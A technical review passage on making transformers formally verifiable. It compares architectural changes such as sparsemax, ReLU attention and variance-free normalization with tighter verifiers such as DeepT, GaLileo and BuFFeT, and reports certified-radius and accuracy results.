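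*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) uses the same Lipschitz argument to derive a certified radius for a linear attention layer and one for a softmax layer. The two formulas have a similar form, so this type of analysis gives no sign that linear attention is fundamentally easier to certify.

### What happens to accuracy

Most softmax-free models were built for speed. Wortsman and colleagues wanted attention that is easier to split across processors, and Ramapuram and colleagues made the attention computation about 17 percent faster at inference. Their accuracy results are encouraging for verification, but many of the models avoid softmax only by normalizing somewhere else.

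Wortsman and colleagues trained small to large vision transformers and found that ReLU attention matched or nearly matched softmax for the same amount of computation. Dividing the ReLU outputs by the number of tokens was important, and several other simple functions did about as well as ReLU. Using no function, which gives unnormalized linear attention, lowered accuracy.

Their main models also apply layer normalization to queries and keys, which brings back a division by a standard deviation. Removing this normalization made little difference in the small models they tested, though they caution that this may not hold for larger ones.

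*Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) also replaced softmax with a scaled ReLU. Accuracy fell from 80.53 to 80.03 percent on DeiT-S and rose from 80.13 to 80.24 percent on Swin-T. Adding layer normalization to the scores raised Swin-T to 81.56 percent, but it would make the model harder to verify again.

Researchers have tested sigmoid attention in language models with up to seven billion parameters. The table shows the average scores that Ramapuram and colleagues reported on nine English benchmarks.

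| Model | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens, extra normalization | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens, extra normalization | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Sigmoid attention can therefore match softmax at this scale, but at 4,096 tokens it did so only with an extra normalization layer on the output of attention. That layer limits the size of the output, which softmax does by averaging, and it adds another input-dependent division for the verifier to handle. The 2,048-token model is better evidence for a design that is easier to verify, because it needed only the bias b = −log n.

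In speech recognition, sigmoid models with 255 million parameters had about the same error rates as softmax models on clips of ordinary length, but training became unstable without normalized queries and keys. Sigmoid attention does not average, so the total weight can grow with the length of the input, and a fixed bias does not correct for that. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, a sigmoid model with a learned bias got 21.8 percent of words wrong, compared with 9.5 percent for softmax. A sigmoid model with a bias of −log n, where n is the input length, got 8.6 percent wrong.

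Linear attention in vision models needs similar help to train well. *SimA* (2022) removes the softmax and divides queries and keys by their ℓ1 norms. Several training runs without this division all failed to converge. Replacing the ℓ1 norms with ℓ2 norms lowered accuracy from 82.1 to 79.2 percent.

The main weakness of linear attention is recall, which means retrieving one particular item from a long input. Suppose a query matches one key exactly, all keys are random 64-dimensional unit vectors, and there are 1,000 other tokens with random values. The matching token scores 1, and each of the others typically scores about ±1/8. Together, the other tokens add noise about four times as large as the value the layer should retrieve.

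ReLU removes the negative scores, but the remaining noise is still almost three times the signal. Softmax with scores multiplied by 12, as in LipsFormer, gives the matching token about 98 percent of the weight. Sigmoid attention with the same scores has noise of about 0.3 times the signal. Training can arrange keys better than random placement does, but a linear layer with 64 coordinates per key can keep at most 64 keys completely separate.

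Two recent theoretical papers prove that the disadvantage exists even with ideal weights. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) studies a task where the correct answer depends on a single token at an unknown position. Softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on this task, but linear attention can't. The gap widens when sequences vary in length, which the paper attributes to linear attention's poor normalization.

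*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies how well attention can remove noise from a data point, given other points from the same two clusters. One softmax layer with two heads can be optimal, but linear attention can't, however many heads or layers it has, because its output is always a linear function of the noisy point.

Hybrid language models can avoid this weakness by keeping softmax attention in some layers. Those layers are still as hard to bound as before, so hybrid models are at most a partial improvement for verification.

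Losing the average can also be an advantage, because a softmax head must distribute a total weight of 1 even when no token is relevant. On a task where a model must act only at a trigger token, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) found that a softmax head put almost all its weight on the first token at every other position. A ReLU head solved the task about equally well without doing this, since it can give every token a weight of zero. Where all scores are negative throughout the ball, a ReLU head outputs exactly zero, and a verifier can skip it.

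## Which changes let a solver check a transformer exactly?

A solver can represent a transformer exactly if every operation is piecewise linear or polynomial. Replacing softmax with sparsemax achieves this, and removing the division from normalization keeps the formulas manageable. Attention still contains products, which are a main reason the exact proofs described below cover only very small transformers or small parts of larger ones.

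### What a solver can represent

One of the solver's constraints requires the prediction to change, so a solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate.

ReLU fits this format with one extra variable. If x lies between −1 and 3, then y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 3z and y ≤ x + 1 − z, where z is 0 or 1.

The constraints force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. Once the solver has fixed z, only linear constraints are left, which are easy to solve. A network with m uncertain ReLUs has up to 2^m combinations to try, so the search can take very long, but it always ends.

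Products of two variables are harder, but a solver can still handle them exactly in principle. Alfred Tarski showed that a single procedure can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. In the 1950s he asked whether such a procedure still exists once the exponential function is added. That question was still open when Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved, in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, that it is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can always verify neural networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for networks with smooth activations.

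A softmax over the two scores t and 0 gives the first token a weight of exactly sigmoid(t), so the same difficulty arises in a transformer, even though softmax does not appear in the theorem.

In practice the obstacle is less absolute. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying neural network controllers, shows that questions about sigmoid networks are decidable if all constraints can be relaxed by a small fixed amount, or without relaxation if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. A solver can enclose the exponential between simpler curves and keep refining them. It fails to reach an answer only if the smallest margin in the ball is zero or extremely close to it. But every refinement adds cases to check, and a softmax layer has one exponential per score.

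Standard normalization causes a different problem. A solver can express the division by σ with polynomials alone, by treating σ as a new variable:

σ² = (1/d) Σ c_i² + ε_s, σ ≥ 0, and y_i · σ = c_i for every coordinate,

where c_i is a centred coordinate and y_i the normalized one. With 256 coordinates, that makes 257 quadratic equations per token at every normalization layer. Variance-free normalization needs none, and it also keeps the ranges of later variables tighter.

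### How sparsemax works

Sparsemax takes the scores and returns the closest point, in Euclidean distance, among all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A short algorithm finds this point. For the scores 0.6, 1.0 and −0.5, it works as follows:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest: 1.0, 0.6, −0.5.
2. Find the support, which is the set of tokens that will get a positive weight. The k-th largest score belongs to it if 1 plus k times that score exceeds the sum of the k largest scores. For k = 1, 2.0 exceeds 1.0. For k = 2, 2.2 exceeds 1.6. For k = 3, −0.5 does not exceed 1.1, so the support has two tokens.
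3. Compute the threshold by adding up the scores in the support, subtracting 1 and dividing by the number of tokens in it: (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3.
4. Subtract the threshold from every score and replace negative results with zero.

The weights, in the original order, are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Softmax would give 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12.

While the same two tokens are the only ones with nonzero weight, each one's weight is (1 + d)/2, where d is its score minus the other's, so the weights are linear in the scores. A token whose score exceeds every other score by at least 1 gets all the attention. Each possible support, meaning the set of tokens with nonzero weight, corresponds to one linear piece, so n scores give 2^n − 1 pieces, or 1,023 per query for ten tokens.

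### Sorting with binary variables

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) turns this algorithm into constraints. Its transformers use sparsemax, ReLU and variance-free normalization. The solver looks for the nearest input that changes the prediction, rather than checking a ball of fixed size, so it returns the exact certified radius up to a chosen maximum.

For n scores, the encoding uses an n × n grid of binary variables with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying the scores by this grid reorders them, and a further constraint requires the result to be in descending order. Another n binary variables ζ_k mark the support. Define

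ρ_k = 1 + k · (k-th largest score) − (sum of the k largest scores),

which is positive exactly when the k-th score belongs to the support. In the example, ρ is 1, 0.6 and −1.6. Two constraints connect it to ζ_k:

ρ_k ≤ ζ_k and −ρ_k + η ≤ M_k · (1 − ζ_k).

M_k is large enough that the second constraint has no effect when ζ_k is 0, and η is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁶. The first constraint forces ζ_k to be 1 when ρ_k is positive, and the second forces ζ_k to be 0 when ρ_k is zero or negative.

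The constant η makes the encoding slightly inexact. If ρ_k lies strictly between 0 and η, neither value of ζ_k satisfies both constraints, so the encoding leaves out a small part of the ball. Setting η to zero would fix this without introducing errors, because both supports give the same weights when ρ_k = 0.

Quadratic constraints remain in three places: reordering, the threshold formula and attention itself. Reordering multiplies binary variables by scores, and the threshold formula multiplies the threshold by the size of the support. One factor in each of these products is a whole number, so a longer list of linear constraints could replace each product. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. When both factors vary continuously, no finite list of linear constraints is equivalent to their product. The solver therefore faces a mixed-integer quadratically constrained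 program, which is much harder to solve than the mixed-integer linear program for ReLU networks.

Sparsemax can also be encoded without sorting. The threshold τ is the only number for which the values max(score − τ, 0) add up to 1, so n ReLU constraints and one linear equation define sparsemax. For ten tokens, this takes 10 binary variables per query instead of 110. The models that Liao and colleagues verified have ten tokens and two heads, and therefore 20 sparsemax operations. Sorting and support would account for about 2,200 of the models' roughly 2,500 binary variables. Removing the sorting may make verification faster, although fewer binary variables do not always speed up a solver.

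### A lane departure warning

The test application was a driver assistance system that predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, to which side, and how soon. The data came from drone recordings of German highways. Each input covers one second in ten steps, with 14 features per step, such as the distance to the lane center and the time to a collision with nearby vehicles. The transformers have two heads with four coordinates each.

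The replacements cost no noticeable accuracy on this task:

| Attention | Normalization | Direction correct, 1 layer | Direction correct, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Standard | 98.01% | 98.55% |
| Softmax | Variance-free | 97.95% | 98.61% |
| Softmax | None | 98.21% | 98.64% |
| Sparsemax | Standard | 98.01% | 98.50% |
| Sparsemax | Variance-free | 98.31% | 98.52% |
| Sparsemax | None | 98.34% | 98.54% |

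With one layer, sparsemax and variance-free normalization together score 0.3 points higher than the standard combination, and with two layers they score 0.03 points lower. These are the best results from training runs of 50 epochs, so such small differences probably mean nothing. The task is also easy enough that feed-forward networks of similar size, with a second feed-forward part in place of attention, reach 97.2 to 98.0 percent.

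In the proofs, the first nine of the ten steps stayed fixed, as did the two yes-or-no features of the last step, so only 12 numbers could change. Encoding the one-layer model still took about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic ones and 400 of other types, such as maxima. Liao and colleagues sped up the search in two ways.

First, they bounded each attention weight before starting the solver. A token's weight is lowest when its own score is lowest and all other scores are highest, and highest in the opposite case. The resulting ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the default range from 0 to 1. The same method works for softmax.

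Second, they divided the ball into shells and searched the innermost one first. Counterexamples often lie close to the original input, and the variables have narrower ranges in a small shell. If time runs out, the shells already searched still give a valid certified radius.

They measured the effect on five inputs with a limit of about an hour each:

| Method | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
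| Solver alone | 2,367 s | 3,602 s |
| With bounds on attention weights | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| With shells of width 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| With both, shells of width 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

The two together are about ten times as fast as the solver alone. The true factor may be larger because the solver alone hit the time limit on some inputs. But the comparison covers only five inputs, and the best shell width varied between them. The method takes almost four minutes per input on a network of about 1,600 neurons, so it is far from practical for larger models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, whose own verifier uses relaxations, describes the encoding as exact but less scalable.

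### Verifiable but not robust

Liao and colleagues used the method to compare transformers with the feed-forward networks. One transformer's certified ℓ1 radius was larger than the feed-forward network's on 26 of 60 inputs, smaller on 32, and equal on two. Chance could easily explain that difference.

The second comparison was less even. They trained five networks of each kind and tested each on 20 inputs, counting an input as robust if no perturbation of size up to 0.01 changed the prediction. The feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in only 69. In the other 31, the average radius was 0.0041. They don't report how these cases were split among the five transformers, so one or two badly trained models could account for many of them.

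An exact solver rejects an input only when it has found a counterexample, so these failures come from the networks, not from loose bounds. Sparsemax and variance-free normalization made the transformers verifiable, and verification then showed that many of their predictions were not robust.

Sparsemax may even contribute to the fragility. It is a projection onto a convex set, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, twice that of softmax. When two tokens share the attention equally, a small change in their scores moves sparsemax weights twice as far as softmax weights. The study has no exact results for softmax transformers, so it can't show whether this matters.

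### A normalization layer made for solvers

Somani applied the same idea to language models in May 2026. The design keeps the overall structure of GPT-2 but uses sparsemax for attention and LeakyReLU in the feed-forward layers. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. For normalization, Somani designed a new layer, Signed L1 BandNorm, which controls the size of a vector without dividing by anything that depends on the input:

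1. Subtract the mean.
2. Separate the positive coordinates from the negative ones and add up the magnitudes on each side.
3. If a side's total is above an upper limit, subtract a threshold from its magnitudes and clip at zero, so that the total equals the limit. If it is below a lower limit, raise the nonzero coordinates by a bounded amount.
4. Put the two sides back together, subtract the mean again, and apply a learned gain and bias.

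For example, the centred vector (3, 1, −2, −2) has a total of 4 on each side. If the upper limit is 2, the threshold is 1 on both sides, and the result is (2, 0, −1, −1). Standard normalization would return (1.41, 0.47, −0.94, −0.94), which keeps the proportions between the coordinates, while BandNorm changes them and can set small coordinates to zero. The third step is the same operation as sparsemax with a different total, so it is piecewise linear too.

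Somani trained models of the size of GPT-2 Small with these replacements:

| Model | Loss on web text | Increase | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, retrained | 3.134 | – | 53.0 |
| Sparsemax only | 3.197 | 0.063 | 55.7 |
| BandNorm only | 3.318 | 0.184 | 61.9 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.330 | 0.196 | 62.1 |

Perplexity also measures prediction error, and lower is better. Sparsemax alone reduces the probability of the correct next token by about 6 percent on average, and the full set of replacements reduces it by 18 percent, mostly because of BandNorm. Phasing out normalization harmed predictions far less in Somani's later experiment, so BandNorm is a poor choice for anyone who can start from a trained model.

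Simpler piecewise-linear layers did worse. One that scales, clips and rescales each coordinate was stable only briefly. Another version with bounded clipping trained stably but predicted poorly. Chen and colleagues had found that a clipped curve matched layer normalization on ViT-Base, so success on image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

### Proofs about parts of a model

A solver may not be able to finish a proof about a model even when the model's formulas can be written down. At GPT-2 size, the products in attention, the many linear pieces of sparsemax and BandNorm, and the width of the network made direct proofs infeasible. Somani therefore proved statements about circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to perform one task when all other connections are set to zero.

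The first circuits came from a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. In one task the model must close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, and in the other it must choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs, and the circuits have three and six connections. For both, the solver proved four properties:

- The circuit chooses the same token as a simple reference program on every input.
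- Changing tokens that are irrelevant to the task does not change the choice.
- Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one input.
- The choice stays the same if every coordinate of the circuit's last hidden vector moves by up to a fixed amount.

Somani points out that running all 128 inputs would establish the first property just as well. The fourth property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many vectors.

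This proof also requires BandNorm to stay on the same linear piece throughout the perturbation. When Somani retrained a BandNorm model, half of the inputs in each task were close to a boundary between pieces, and the verifier returned "unknown". Searches found no counterexample, so the model may well have been robust. A version without normalization allowed a direct proof, so BandNorm caused this failure even though it was meant to make verification easier.

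How much any of this says about the full model depends on what the solver checked:

| Object of the proof | What else must hold for the full model to make the same choices |
|---|---|
| Full model, as in the lane departure study | Nothing |
| Extracted circuit | Circuit and model agree on every input in the domain |
| Surrogate | Circuit and model agree, and so do surrogate and circuit |

A surrogate is a small ReLU network trained to imitate a circuit that is too complicated for the solver. Somani used surrogates to test whether short programs describe what a circuit does. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that one program matched the surrogate on all inputs up to a set length. For a quotation circuit, the best program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which they differed.

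However, even when the circuit and the full model make the same choices, a property proved for the circuit does not always hold for the full model. The robustness proof is about the circuit's last hidden vector, and in the full model that vector also contains the contributions that the circuit leaves out.

A later revision reached GPT-2 size by further changing the model so that the relevant attention head became a fixed program that picks tokens by a rule. Somani then retrained only that head's value and output matrices. In earlier small-scale attempts with fewer restrictions, the behavior had sometimes moved to a different head during retraining, which made the installed program irrelevant.

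Replacing queries and keys with a fixed rule leaves a solver almost nothing to search. For a given prompt, the program's selection and the sign of every LeakyReLU input are known, so the verifier only has to do exact arithmetic with fractions. Checking all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. The proof covers only these prompts, which include every prompt used to develop and test the circuit. It also describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a computer running the model rounds every result.

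### Hard attention

A head that picks a token is close to what theorists call hard attention. Bollig describes two versions that replace softmax in theoretical work. Leftmost-hard attention gives all the weight to the token with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the earliest token, so the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7 produce the weights 0, 1, 0 and 0. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the tokens tied for the highest score, which gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

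For inputs of a fixed length, leftmost-hard attention would be even easier for a solver to handle than sparsemax. Every weight is 0 or 1, so linear constraints can replace the products of weights and values, leaving only the products of queries and keys. But the output jumps when the two highest scores swap places, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the choice of token gives ordinary gradient training no signal.

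Theorists mostly use hard attention to study questions about inputs of any length, such as whether a transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two transformers accept the same texts. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that both questions are decidable when each query selects exactly one token. But both are EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions every algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. A transformer of size polynomial in n can count to 2^(2^n), and the shortest text it accepts can be that long, so testing every text up to a feasible length cannot show that a transformer accepts none.

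Without hard attention or limited precision, there may be no algorithm that can check a transformer exactly. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) showed that, for transformer encoders as theorists usually define them, it is undecidable whether a model accepts at least one input. The problem becomes decidable for models with fixed-width arithmetic, which all real computers use, but remains extremely hard. Checking robustness around one given input avoids this particular difficulty because the number of tokens is fixed.

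## Is it better to change the model or to improve the verifier?

The answer depends on the operation. No published verifier appears to handle the division in layer normalization well, so removing it is still the only remedy with good evidence. For attention, better verifiers have considerably enlarged certified radii without changing the model or its accuracy. Global Lipschitz certificates still require a change to attention, because they need a finite Lipschitz constant and ordinary dot-product attention has none.

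### The two cases

A perfect verifier would find the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, but it wouldn't make the network's operations less steep. If the network is steep there, the true minimum may be negative, and then only a different network can be certified. Liao and colleagues' exact solver found counterexamples in 31 of 100 transformer cases, and no tighter relaxation could have certified those cases.

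Changing the model also has a practical advantage, since the developer does the extra work once, in training, while a slower verifier takes extra time on every input.

The main argument for improving the verifier is that a certificate for a modified model does not cover the model people use. A better verifier also does not change the model's accuracy, and it works on every model built from the same operations. It can prove a network robust when earlier bounds were too loose to do so.

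### Tighter bounds on the same attention

Most of this work starts from CROWN-BaF, Shi and colleagues' method, which carries linear bounds forward through attention and backward through everything else.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which describes sets of inputs with zonotopes. Each neuron's value is represented as a fixed number plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which all neurons share. For example, if x = 2 + e and y = 3 + e, with e anywhere between −1 and 1, then y − x is exactly 1. With plain intervals, the bounds on y − x would be −1 and 3. Ordinary zonotopes suit ℓ∞ balls, and DeepT extends them to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

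Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also certify classifiers on long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms, a more realistic threat than a ball around one embedding. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

CROWN-BaF relaxes softmax step by step, and each relaxation widens the ranges that the next one has to handle. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole softmax in one step. A token's weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so the lowest weight occurs at a known corner of the score ranges. The verifier anchors a plane at that corner and chooses its slope separately for each score, so the work grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of exponentially. Running times are about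 the same as with CROWN-BaF.

Two papers from 2026 tighten the products instead. For x between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, the product xy has two linear upper bounds with the same average gap:

4x + y − 4 and 2x + 3y − 6.

When x is between 1 and 3 and y is between 2 and 4, a verifier can use either 4x + y − 4 or 2x + 3y − 6 as an upper bound on xy. Which bound is better depends on what the network computes next. For xy − 2y, the first gives an upper limit of 6 and the second gives 4, which is exact. For xy − 3x − 2y, both give −3, but their average, 3x + 2y − 5, gives the true maximum of −5.

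Huang and colleagues therefore let the verifier use any mix of the two bounds for each product. It tunes the mixes by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin. On three-layer Yelp models, this increased the average ℓ2 radius from 0.1300 to 0.1415, and the radius grew in 58 of 60 test cases. They also tried tangent planes to a curved bound, which generally helped less.

BuFFeT, the verifier in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, searches the same family of mixes. It expresses the lower of the two upper bounds with a ReLU, so that existing methods for relaxing ReLU can choose the mix. On six-layer models, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as CROWN-BaF's. But the search is slow, and finding the radius for a six-layer SST model took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 for CROWN-BaF.

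A faster version of BuFFeT picks one of the two bounds by a simple rule. It takes at most 1.7 times as long as CROWN-BaF and reaches radii up to 1.8 times as large, but it does worse on some inputs. The printed rule compares two numbers that are always equal if the query and key ranges are plain intervals, so its choices presumably depend on how the code computes those ranges.

Vertex-Softmax, a method by Rezazadeh and Davoodi, computes exact bounds on a softmax-weighted sum when the values are fixed and each score lies in a known interval. The sum is smallest when the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and all other tokens have their lowest, so finding the minimum only requires checking each possible cutoff between the two groups. With values of −1, 0 and 2 and scores between 0 and 1, the four possible cutoffs give sums of 0.33, −0.15, −0.11 and 0.33, so the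 minimum is −0.15.

This raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3 to 77.8 percent in a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with images cut into 16 patches and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. The gain was smaller in a complete block with a residual addition and a feed-forward layer. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.02, certified accuracy rose from 5.6 to 14.0 percent, with a clean accuracy of 70.8 percent.

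Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no verifier can do better if it knows only the values and the score intervals. In their synthetic tests with 16 tokens, the average gap between the certified bound and the best attack was 0.553 with their own implementation of GaLileo's method and 0.521 with the exact solution. Solving that step exactly removed only 6 percent of the gap, so little remains to be gained there. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the correlations that the method ignores, although a stronger attack would also narrow it.

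### How much of the decline with depth is looseness

Zhang and colleagues also built a zonotope version of GaLileo and compared it with DeepT. Together with their main results, this gives the following average ℓ2 radii for Yelp models with 128 coordinates per token:

| Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo, linear bounds | DeepT | GaLileo, zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
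| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 0.025 | 0.068 |

When the model grows from three layers to six, the certified radius falls by a factor of 24 with CROWN-BaF but only by a factor of 2.2 with DeepT. If both verifiers ran on the same models, CROWN-BaF proved less than 10 percent of the radius that DeepT proved at six layers. The test sentences may have differed, but in another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, varying the sentence length changed CROWN-BaF's six-layer average only by about a factor of two.

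DeepT's results are the best evidence for working on the verifier. Much of the apparent fragility of deep models came from the verifier's loose bounds, and describing the input set differently made them much tighter. DeepT took about twice as long as CROWN-BaF on six-layer models and four times as long on three-layer models.

Zonotopes do not solve the problem of depth in general. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* passed a richer kind of zonotope through a four-layer synthetic transformer one layer at a time. With perturbations of 0.005, it certified 12.5 percent of cases at the third layer and none at the fourth. The paper recovered the failed cases by approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function around the input. But it estimated the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which can miss the largest error, so the error has no proven limit and the recovered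 results are not certificates in the strict sense.

Verifying transformers on images also remains difficult. GaLileo certified vision transformers on MNIST with an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00068 for two layers and 0.00001 for four. If pixels run from 0 to 1, even the larger radius is about a sixth of one gray level.

### Whether any of them handles standard normalization

Running these verifiers on models that keep the division would most directly test whether the architectural change is still needed, but none of the published experiments clearly does this. Zhang and colleagues removed the division for GaLileo and state that Bonaert and colleagues had already done so for DeepT. The Vertex-Softmax models have a single attention block, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi point out that they did not test deep transformers with layer normalization. BuFFeT's models also omit the division, except perhaps the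 two versions of TinyBERT, and Huang and colleagues' models probably omit it too.

The size of the remaining gap is therefore unknown for every verifier since 2020. Shi and colleagues made the only direct measurement so far. Relative to the distance to the nearest harmful word, their certified radii were roughly 370 to 2,900 times smaller with the division than without it. If DeepT's 28-fold gain carried over in full, the gap would still be at least 13-fold.

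These methods mostly improve the bounds on attention, so there is little reason to expect their gains to carry over to layer normalization. GaLileo's treatment of softmax, for example, requires each output to move in only one direction as any one input grows, so it does not directly extend to layer normalization. For the vector (2, x, 0, 0), the first normalized output rises from 1.41 to 1.73 as x goes from −2 to 0, then falls to 1.51 at x = 1. An output's extremes may therefore lie inside the input range instead of at a corner.

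A zonotope might do better, since it keeps some of the connection between the numerator and the standard deviation. An experiment could test this with little compute by training the same one-layer classifier with and without the division, then certifying both with each verifier. Until then, the case for removing the division rests on older results that showed very large differences, and newer verifiers have not weakened it.

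### Why the multiples cannot be ranked

| Verifier | Models | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues) | Text, no division | CROWN-BaF | Average radius 28 times as large |
| GaLileo (Zhang and colleagues) | Text, 3 to 12 layers, no division | CROWN-BaF | Average radius up to 3.24 times as large |
| Parameterized product bounds (Huang and colleagues) | Text, 1 to 3 layers, probably no division | Linear bounds of Shi and colleagues, propagated backward | Average radius 9% larger (Yelp, 3 layers, ℓ2) |
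| BuFFeT (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*) | Text, 1 to 6 layers, no division, plus TinyBERT | CROWN-BaF | Radius up to 3.6 times as large (6 layers, ℓ1) |
| Vertex-Softmax (Rezazadeh and Davoodi) | Images, one block | CROWN | Certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% (ℓ∞ radius of 0.03) |

The results for DeepT and BuFFeT use different baselines, so they don't show that DeepT is about eight times as good. The code that accompanies *DeepT* includes CROWN-BaF as the baseline. Huang and colleagues compare BuFFeT with backward propagation, and they state that DeepT beats backward propagation only on speed, not on certified radii. DeepT could still certify larger radii than CROWN-BaF if mixing forward and backward bounds, as CROWN-BaF does, makes the bounds much looser in deeper models. In the one small test that Shi and colleagues ran, however,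 mixing barely loosened them.

The choice of statistic matters even more. Huang and colleagues mix the same two bounds as BuFFeT and report an average gain of 9 percent over 60 cases at three layers. BuFFeT reports a gain of 3.6 times, but that is the best single result at six layers. BuFFeT's appendix also uses a third measure, the lower bound on the margin at a fixed radius, which improved by only 0.5 percent on a three-layer SST model.

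The possible improvement also depends on how far the baseline is below the largest radius that could be certified. In the one-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, the average certified radius was 48 percent of the distance to the nearest harmful word, so no valid verifier could more than roughly double it. With three layers, the limit was a factor of 15. A 28-fold gain is possible only where the baseline certifies a very small fraction of the possible radius.

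How much a better verifier increases the radius depends on the norm and the model. On a six-layer Yelp model with 512 coordinates per token, GaLileo's radius was 2.91 times CROWN-BaF's in the ℓ1 norm, 1.89 times in ℓ2 and 1.59 times in ℓ∞. The GaLileo paper's abstract gives a ratio of 3.24, but the largest in its table for this comparison is 2.91. On three-layer SST models, GaLileo's radius was at most 9 percent larger.

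The methods can be combined because they tighten different steps. In BuFFeT's fixed-radius test, an earlier relaxation of softmax improved the margin bound by 1.2 percent, and adding BuFFeT's product bounds raised the improvement to 1.6 percent. Verifiers and model changes can be combined in the same way. Most of the text experiments above drop the division from the model and use the verifier to bound the dot products and softmax.

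### Whether a proof about a modified model transfers

Suppose a verifier proves that a modified model's margin stays above 2 throughout a ball. The certificate would also hold for the original model if the two margins differed by less than 2 throughout that ball. But proving this would require tight bounds on the original model, which the verifier had already failed to obtain. Comparing the models on test inputs would not prove it.

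Proofs about modified models are still useful for research. They show which operations make the bounds loose, and a method for bounding products applies to any transformer that contains those products. But these proofs give no assurance about someone else's unmodified model.

The alternative is to convert a trained model and then deploy the converted version. The certificate then applies to the model in use, so it doesn't need to transfer to another model. The main concern becomes how much the conversion changed the model. Phasing out the division in GPT-2 raised its average loss only slightly, while CertViT's conversion of vision transformers lowered their accuracy by several points.

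Average figures are not enough to judge a conversion. Two sentiment classifiers that are each right 91.5 percent of the time could agree on every review or disagree on as many as 17 percent of them. A developer should measure how often the original and converted models give the same answer, and look separately for rare failures like those of GPT-2 XL without normalization. Attacking both models would show whether the conversion made the network more or less robust, which can't be determined from certified radii alone.

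The resulting certificate covers the converted weights, one input and one ball around it. It usually assumes exact arithmetic. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that their proofs hold for real numbers, while their large experiments use ordinary rounding. In a check on Fashion-MNIST, every positive margin bound was at least 0.0001, so rounding is unlikely to have changed a result, though this is not a proof.

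Someone who wants to keep the original model could run it alongside the converted one and return an answer only when the two agree. If the converted model is certified to give one label throughout a ball of inputs, the combined system can return only that label or no answer within the ball, whatever the unverified original does. An attacker could still make the system withhold an answer, and it would also withhold answers on ordinary inputs whenever the two models disagree.
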